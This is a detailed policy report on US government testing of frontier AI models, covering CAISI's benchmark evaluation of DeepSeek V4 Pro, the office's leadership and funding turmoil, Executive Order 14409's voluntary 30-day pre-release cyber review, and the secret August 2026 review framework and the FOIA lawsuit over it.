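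The evaluation used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, in five fields. CAISI built two of them, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult security puzzles in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program. In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. CAISI has kept PortBench private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

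| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
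| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI took several steps to make the comparison fair. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran DeepSeek's model with the company's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. Each agent could use up to one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, weighted here by type) on the cyber test and PortBench, and up to 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified.

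To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is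 much weaker evidence of a difference in ability, because their margins of error overlap.

CAISI estimated the lag by plotting these scores against release dates, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models that were already public. It had also tested unreleased American models but left them out of the estimate, so the gap between the two countries' best systems may have been greater than eight months.

The single score also depends on the assumption that a stronger model is stronger by the same amount on every kind of task. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, but fell well behind it on cyber, PortBench and abstract reasoning, so a different mix of benchmarks would give a different lag. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks flattered its model more than CAISI's did. Neither choice is the only reasonable one, though CAISI committed to its own in advance.

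The cyber result matters most for security but is one of the less certain ones. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the 285 puzzles and used the statistical model to estimate its score on the full set. Outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench test because the tasks are private. CAISI also noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, software and budgets. It had not yet published a full account of its method.

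The report also compared costs, using GPT-5.4 mini as the closest American model in price and ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This comparison is useful to a buyer or to an official following the competition with China, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. The science benchmarks test expert reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. That reasoning is related to weapons work, but the results don't show whether the model would help somebody make a pathogen.

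Tests of this kind also use fixed tasks in a controlled setting, but companies increasingly sell agents that act on the open internet. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says there is still no standard process for testing the safety of those agents, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of an Associated Press story.

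### How much the public sees

In its May announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. About five reports were public by then. Two covered pre-release tests that CAISI had run with its British counterpart when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The other three were on Chinese models: a group of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the Kimi report, NIST scored models on alignment with the Chinese Communist Party as well as on cyber, science and mathematics, in keeping with Lutnick's request to look for foreign influence.

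The five published reports cover about one in eight of 40 evaluations, but the true share may be lower. NIST gave the figure of "more than 40 such evaluations" directly after describing tests under the agreements with developers. If it was counting only those tests, the total excludes the reports on Chinese models, and the two joint reports make up about one in twenty. Either way, outsiders cannot check most of CAISI's work.

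There are good reasons to keep some test results private, since a detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or show an attacker which weaknesses to look for. A short summary of what CAISI tested and whether the developer fixed the problems would carry less risk. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, contrasted AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, publish the data and set national standards.

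In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked two White House officials on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter, which his office released as *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also wanted CAISI to work alongside the National Security Agency, which Trump's order had given a leading role in testing.

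The pause was not complete. The office's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. The Associated Press nevertheless reported in November that the office had stopped publishing its research. The assessment may have come out before officials fully enforced the pause, or they may have exempted Chinese models.

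### Money and legal standing

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press, which called it "tiny" and said that some staff had left. In early 2025, CAISI narrowly avoided large cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The five companies in the testing programme are constantly developing new models, and testing them is only part of the office's job.

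The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* that CAISI provides "a base of expertise" but that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires. It proposed that the Commerce Department sponsor a new national laboratory for AI. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A stronger CAISI could save the company from dealing with several agencies, and government tests may reassure its customers.

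Congress has not written CAISI into law, although some members have drafted bills that would do so. One Commerce Secretary created the office by announcement and another renamed it the same way, so a later one could presumably close it. By October 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's description of its work is close to the Commerce Department's from June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

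### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, said officials had asked him to resign. Burns had moved across the country for the job and given up his Anthropic shares.

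The department gave a different explanation. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but said the department had decided "to move in a different direction" while he was still joining. That does not rule out the Post's explanation. A director who had recently worked for a company that CAISI tests might well seem to favour it, and selling the shares would not fully remove that concern. But many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. If the White House turned Burns away because his former employer had fallen out with the administration, other researchers might reasonably hesitate to apply.

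The department appointed Chris Fall in his place. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. He announced the new agreements in May and resigned in July, after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head while remaining NIST director. The department said it would name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

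### Closer to the White House

During these changes, the White House took a larger part in running the office. In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI, which would have been around the time Burns joined and left. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce.

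In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do the work. Others thought that being closer to the president would give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

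Both could turn out to be right. Earlier in the year, NDTV described CAISI as on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions, and testing helps little if nobody with power reads the results. But officials who can act quickly on a finding can also suppress it, and outsiders would have trouble noticing either while most reports stay private. None of the accounts from October and November gives an example of the White House altering a result.

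### Expertise and goodwill

The argument for voluntary testing is that it lets the government learn quickly. The first two companies signed in August 2024, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if all of them took place after those signings. A regulator with inspection powers would first have needed a statute and then rules, and would probably have faced lawsuits. CAISI could also change its agreements as the technology changed, and NIST said it had drafted them with that in mind. Budd credited this kind of partnership with making NIST's experts "a trusted resource" for the companies. That trust is useful because a developer that regards testers as partners is more likely to give them a version of its model without safeguards and explain how to get the best out of it.

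The argument against voluntary testing is that the companies decide how much the government learns. A developer can stop cooperating, and even large companies such as Meta and Amazon can be absent from the list. Testers who need access to the next model also have a reason to avoid embarrassing its developer. In a broader objection also reported by 24-ore, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that letting the laboratories police their own models weakens independent checks.

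CAISI's published work fits this worry, since it has been most open about Chinese companies, whose cooperation it doesn't need. But this is weak evidence, because trade secrets, national security and Lutnick's interest in foreign models could all produce the same pattern. When publication slowed in June, the reported order came from the administration rather than from any developer.

So far the companies have remained fairly willing to cooperate. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, and OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI. Neither case shows what a developer would do if testers found a serious problem shortly before an expensive launch. The company would then have the most to lose from cooperating, and CAISI would have no power to delay the launch.

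## Executive Order 14409 and the 30-day review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing federal agencies to strengthen their own defences against AI-assisted hacking and to design a voluntary process for seeing the models that are best at hacking before other outsiders do. He still opposed heavy regulation. In the opening lines of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order followed his officials' alarm over a model that Anthropic had announced eight weeks earlier.

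### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

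One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. Another had been for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

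Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable tool. Anthropic also said it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

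Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently. This matters because a company has commercial reasons to call its product dangerously capable, and outsiders could not check most of the claimed flaws, since Anthropic withheld the details until someone had fixed them. In an extract published by OODA Loop, a security news site, the institute reported that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, which would take human professionals days. The testers had told the model to attack and given it network access, so the result shows what it can do in an attacker's hands but is weaker evidence of how it would perform against a well-defended target.

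Anthropic's restraint could gain only a little time. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. The government was also poorly placed to respond. Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, had lost about a third of its staff since Trump returned to office. Her sources said officials feared AI-enabled attacks before the midterm elections.

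The White House was already influencing who could use the model. The administration blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, an action that the law firm Jones Walker dates to 30 April. No published procedure governed that decision.

### From required review to a voluntary draft

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory government oversight of new models before their release, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). Officials had not agreed on a design. Some wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. Other options included a formal review.

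Two days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, made the idea sound stricter. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted him describing a process in which companies would release models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before it can be sold. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took this as a sign that an approval system was unlikely.

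According to Mitchell, one earlier draft required developers to give the government early access, and some officials wanted to make review a condition of federal contracts. A contract condition, which Trump had already used in his "woke AI" order, would have been easier to defend. By 20 May only a voluntary version remained, and it put off deciding what to do if the reviewers found a model dangerous.

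Trump faced pressure from both sides of his coalition. Steve Bannon, a longtime ally, and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to require testing of the most advanced models. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, opposed even the voluntary draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who lobbied against the draft.

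The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning and warned that a voluntary system could become a licensing regime in practice, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and would do nothing to endanger the American lead. Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that several chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

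Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the shelved draft in full, and its text differs from some earlier descriptions. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) had described a plan for developers to share models "at least 90 days" before public release. The draft set 90 days as a maximum ("up to 90 days") and counted back from release to trusted partners rather than public release. Either officials softened the text in its last days or the early accounts were wrong.

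Trump signed the revised order in private twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes from the draft. The signed order shortens the review period from 90 days to 30. It also requires the agencies designing the process to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, whereas the draft named only the director.

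Observers disagreed about who had won. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, presented the result as proof that the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, still dominated. Cooksey is right that the government's role survived almost intact. But that role had never included stopping a release, in May or in June, so Sacks's side had given up little that affected companies' launches.

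### How section 3 works

In Section 3, Trump put three departments in charge of designing the review process: the Treasury, the Pentagon through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through CISA. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks. The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult the National Cyber Director, Trump's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

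They had to start with a set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the benchmarking process would be classified. The order gives no reason for the secrecy, but it would keep developers from training on the answers, as with CAISI's private PortBench, and avoid revealing which kinds of attack the NSA knows how to carry out.

The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that passes a threshold on those benchmarks. Under Biden's compute threshold, a company could work out before training whether its model would exceed the limit. The new threshold is based directly on a dangerous ability, but developers cannot know where it lies unless officials tell them. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

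The order is unclear about who decides what. Agencies are to "determine the threshold", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The director could therefore be responsible for setting the threshold, ruling on each model, or both. Just Security's legal commentary *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* interprets the determination as a ruling on individual models. That reading is practical, because somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Commerce is not on that list, although its staff had been testing frontier models for longer than any other civilian office.

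A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered, but it doesn't have to. The order sets no deadline for an answer, and it gives officials no way to make a company submit an unreleased model for review.

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The framework must include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider theft. The order does not specify what officials should do with the model during that time. A former federal official who had seen the May draft gave a partial answer in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, saying that intelligence agencies had relied on "a lot of hand holding" from the companies in earlier tests and now felt ready to take a model and examine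 it themselves.

The government and the developer also choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order does not define a trusted partner, list criteria for choosing one or cover disagreements between the government and the developer. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. Anthropic had already chosen partners for Project Glasswing and announced them as its own. Section 3 would give officials a regular part in such choices.

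The last clause of section 3 rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The May draft contained the same words. The clause stops officials from citing section 3 to make a company wait for permission, but it does not prevent Congress from creating a licensing requirement or a president from trying to create one under another power. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have set up a licensing system through this order anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support one.

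Under a general clause at the end of the order, no one can enforce the order against the government in court. If officials kept a company's model for 45 days, the company could not sue them for breaking the order's 30-day limit, though it might have a claim under a separate confidentiality agreement.

### Counting back from 1 October

Several news reports described the 30 days as ending with a model's public release, among them the Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Under the order, the 30 days end with the model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier. The Washington Times (2026) had noticed this in the May draft, describing the preview as "ahead of release to partners, let alone the general public".

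Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on 1 October. The table shows the earliest date the government could get access under each of the two versions of the order, and under the 14-day period that some in industry wanted, according to BGR.

| Version | Maximum access before partner release | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| May draft | 90 days | 3 July |
| Signed order | 30 days | 1 September |
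| Industry proposal | 14 days | 17 September |

All three are maximums, so a developer could offer less time without departing from the text. To use the full 30 days, the developer would need a ruling by 1 September that the model was covered, so it would have to ask in August or earlier.

The date of public release does not affect the calculation. If the partners worked with the model for two months and the developer released it to everyone on 1 December, the government would have first had access 91 days before the public. The common description of the 30 days would be correct only if the developer released the model to partners and the public on the same day. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partners' early access. It also does not make clear whether the government must give up its access on 1 October or can keep it alongside the partners.

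Mythos Preview shows why the drafters might have counted the review period back from the partner release. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks when the company announced it on 7 April, and Anthropic had no plan to release it generally. A period counted back from public release would have had no starting date. Under section 3, the government would have received the model before those first partners did.

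The shorter period also makes the work more manageable for whoever does the testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered and evenly spaced, officials would have had about six models to examine at any one time under a 90-day review, and about two under a 30-day review. But testers would have less time to find problems in each model, and the Congressional Research Service listed a review too short to identify the risks among the order's possible gaps.

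A month's wait can still put a developer at a disadvantage when a competitor is about to launch. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that developers consider whether to build the period into their release schedules. A company that did its own final testing in the same weeks might lose little or no time.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

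A model that finds thousands of flaws creates a lot of work for the people who have to fix them. Section 2 of the order told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" by 2 July, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director and working with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for flaws to avoid duplication and interference, confirm that the flaws were real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

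The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found the details "sparse". The choice of the Treasury was unexpected, because CISA or NIST might have led such a technical job. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the choice reflected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy since Mythos Preview appeared. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse in the 2027 budget and that the order relied on existing funds.

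The rest of section 2 concerns the government's own networks and organisations that cannot afford much security. CISA was to issue directives for civilian agencies and make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet issued with the order, put the defence of government networks first. A separate section of the order directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

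### What the order leaves out

Cyber capability alone decides whether a model is covered. A model that gave an untrained person real help with a pathogen would fall outside section 3 if it were only average at hacking. Biden's definition was wider. The order does not mention CAISI, which still tested for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore," Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, told Axios. A person familiar with the matter also told Axios that CAISI had been instructed to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order. The person did not say who gave the instructions.

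The narrow scope has a practical justification. Mythos Preview had given the government a specific and urgent problem, and early access can help defenders fix software flaws sooner. A month's warning about a model that helps with pathogens would also be useful, but there is no equivalent of a software patch to distribute.

The order also sets no consequence for a bad result. If NSA testers found in September that a model could take control of equipment at power stations, they could tell the developer and urge it to wait. The developer could add safeguards, reduce the number of partners, or go ahead on 1 October as planned. Officials could refuse to agree on the partners, but the developer could then leave the voluntary process and choose its own. Section 3 gives nobody the power to delay a release. Mitchell had reported on 20 May that the draft left this question for later, and the text Trump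 signed in June left it unresolved.

Early access can still be useful without such a power, because officials who know what a model can do have time to protect their own systems and warn others. That benefit depends on developers taking part and on agencies protecting what they learn. The Congressional Research Service warned that putting sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

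### Industry support and the two main criticisms

Industry cautiously supported the order. OpenAI reportedly backed the May draft, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, briefly endorsed the signed order on social media. Caleb Max, chief executive of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, did not fully endorse the order in the group's *Response to WH Executive Order*. He said "the details will matter", asked for protection of intellectual property and a framework that worked for companies of all sizes, and called on Congress to replace the patchwork of state laws. BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point", while acknowledging disagreement over the 30 days. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, quoted by IAPP, defended the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security".

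The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Sources at leading developers had told Axios in May that they wanted to get defensive tools to the right people faster and saw partnership as a way to avoid harsher measures. Just Security adds that large developers also had a competitive motive, because they would help to write the framework and choose the partners, and could use both to protect their lead over smaller rivals. It also cites advice from another law firm, A&O Shearman, that companies contact the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. That advice shows that early access could be valuable to a business, but not that officials would grant it as a favour.

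In a statement quoted by Lennett, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called the order "voluntary" and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Many of the conservatives who had written to Trump before the signing also wanted mandatory testing. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluation of advanced models because no single company should make such decisions alone. Under a voluntary review, developers that expect to fail the tests have the strongest reason not to take part.

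Other critics feared that developers would have no real choice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that open-ended orders give officials ways to influence much more than security, possibly including what models may say. Cooksey reported a similar fear in industry that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Their concern is more about the many other things a company may want from the government than about the wording of section 3, so the no-licensing clause does little to answer it.

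The two criticisms are compatible because the order gives officials a say in who gets a valuable model, based on tests the public cannot inspect, without giving them formal power over a dangerous one. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted before the signing that this would let the government pick winners and losers, and that organisations left out might be less prepared for new attacks. They still thought these drawbacks were worth accepting because, they argued, without an order the government would go on getting access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless".

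The administration's intervention in Project Glasswing supports their argument, because officials were restricting access to a model more than a month before Trump signed the order. A written process could make such decisions more predictable if officials kept to it. But the order did not require them to, and they could still ask a developer for something the framework did not cover.

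## How the review has worked since June 2026

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and more than seven weeks before officials finished the framework. The government then used mandatory export controls, instead of the voluntary review, to force the model off the market for about 18 days.

### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had prompted the order. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had added guardrails to Fable 5. Officials still feared that foreign adversaries might use it to attack American companies and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the controls also covered a related model, Mythos 5,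 and that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the two models returned. She does not describe the changes.

Export controls restrict the transfer of particular goods, software and technology to foreigners. Congress has authorised them by statute, and a company that violates them can face penalties. They can also affect American customers, because a developer that sells access over the internet cannot easily check every user's nationality. That may be why these controls took Fable 5 off the market both in the United States and abroad. The order's clause against licensing did not prevent this, since it limits only how officials may read section 3.

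Anthropic could not have used the order's review for this launch. To give officials the full 30 days before 9 June, it would have had to hand over the model by 10 May, about three weeks before Trump signed the order. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how well the review works. It does show that officials had a stronger power and were willing to use it on a model already on sale, when an interruption harms customers more than a later launch would have.

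On 18 June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. This fairly describes what happened to Fable 5. A developer who read the order on 8 June would have learned that offering a model for review was voluntary, but would have found no warning about export controls.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June and released the model to the public on 9 July. Forlini writes that the government "worked closely" with OpenAI before the public launch, while SiliconANGLE says the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release. These accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may have cooperated closely on a plan it did not choose.

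Developers often release a model to a small group of users first, so OpenAI might have held a preview anyway. If SiliconANGLE is right, though, the White House influenced when different customers got the model. Neither account identifies a legal power behind the instruction. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but it had good reason to agree because the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market. Forlini does not mention any change to the model's safeguards.

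On 21 July, Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini reports no delay or change to the launch, so this may have been the kind of early access the order's drafters intended.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies but would not describe the framework's contents. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported the confirmation without details.

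White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies were among those present. Reports differed on whether the text was a draft or finished. Some of Mitchell's sources in *SCOOP* (2026) described a framework that would keep changing with the technology, which may explain the difference.

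Officials also told the companies that they would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details. But officials also said they would hold a public event later in August to promote it, according to Semafor.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed at the meetings, who spoke to Axios for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described the following terms:

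- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment. Rules limit employees' access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office or agency in charge.
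- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once their developers have released them.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. An early version could behave differently from the final product, so officials learn more by testing a nearly finished model, including how well its safeguards work. But if testers find a serious problem at that stage, the developer has little time to fix it without postponing the launch.

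The order's definition makes no exception for open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw, but the framework's narrower definition reportedly excludes them. Mark MacCarthy argued in Tech Policy Press on 14 August that the review should include them. Protect Democracy (2026) later submitted his article to a court.

Mitchell reported that administration officials told companies they might add open models to the review later. She also reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, therefore had access to the people making the decision, but Mitchell does not say that Huang asked for the exemption or influenced it.

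### Which companies joined

The White House has not published a list of participants. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements after the 4 August meeting. An article carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. That list closely matches the reported guests at the meeting, and a company can attend a briefing without agreeing to submit a model. Nvidia might have gone mainly to discuss open models, which the framework does not cover.

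The evidence of participation is stronger for the three companies that commented on the draft. OpenAI and Google had also let the government see models before release in July, before the framework existed. They were therefore likely to continue, but this does not prove they accepted the new terms.

Semafor reported concern in the industry that smaller developers left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems anyway, but a company near the threshold would still want to know whether it was covered. Theresa Payton, who was White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

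### What the lawsuit brought out

The non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). This law lets anyone request federal records, with exemptions for matters such as national security and trade secrets. The group sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect while a case continues (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

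Protect Democracy wanted a quick answer because, it argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), new models were already going through the review. Congress was also due to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said the GOLD EAGLE programme needed. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse, apparently the one for software flaws that Trump ordered in June.

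The first reply contained 132 pages, which the group gave to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), Marcus judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

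On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which had hosted the August meeting, sent a letter and an index of the withheld documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

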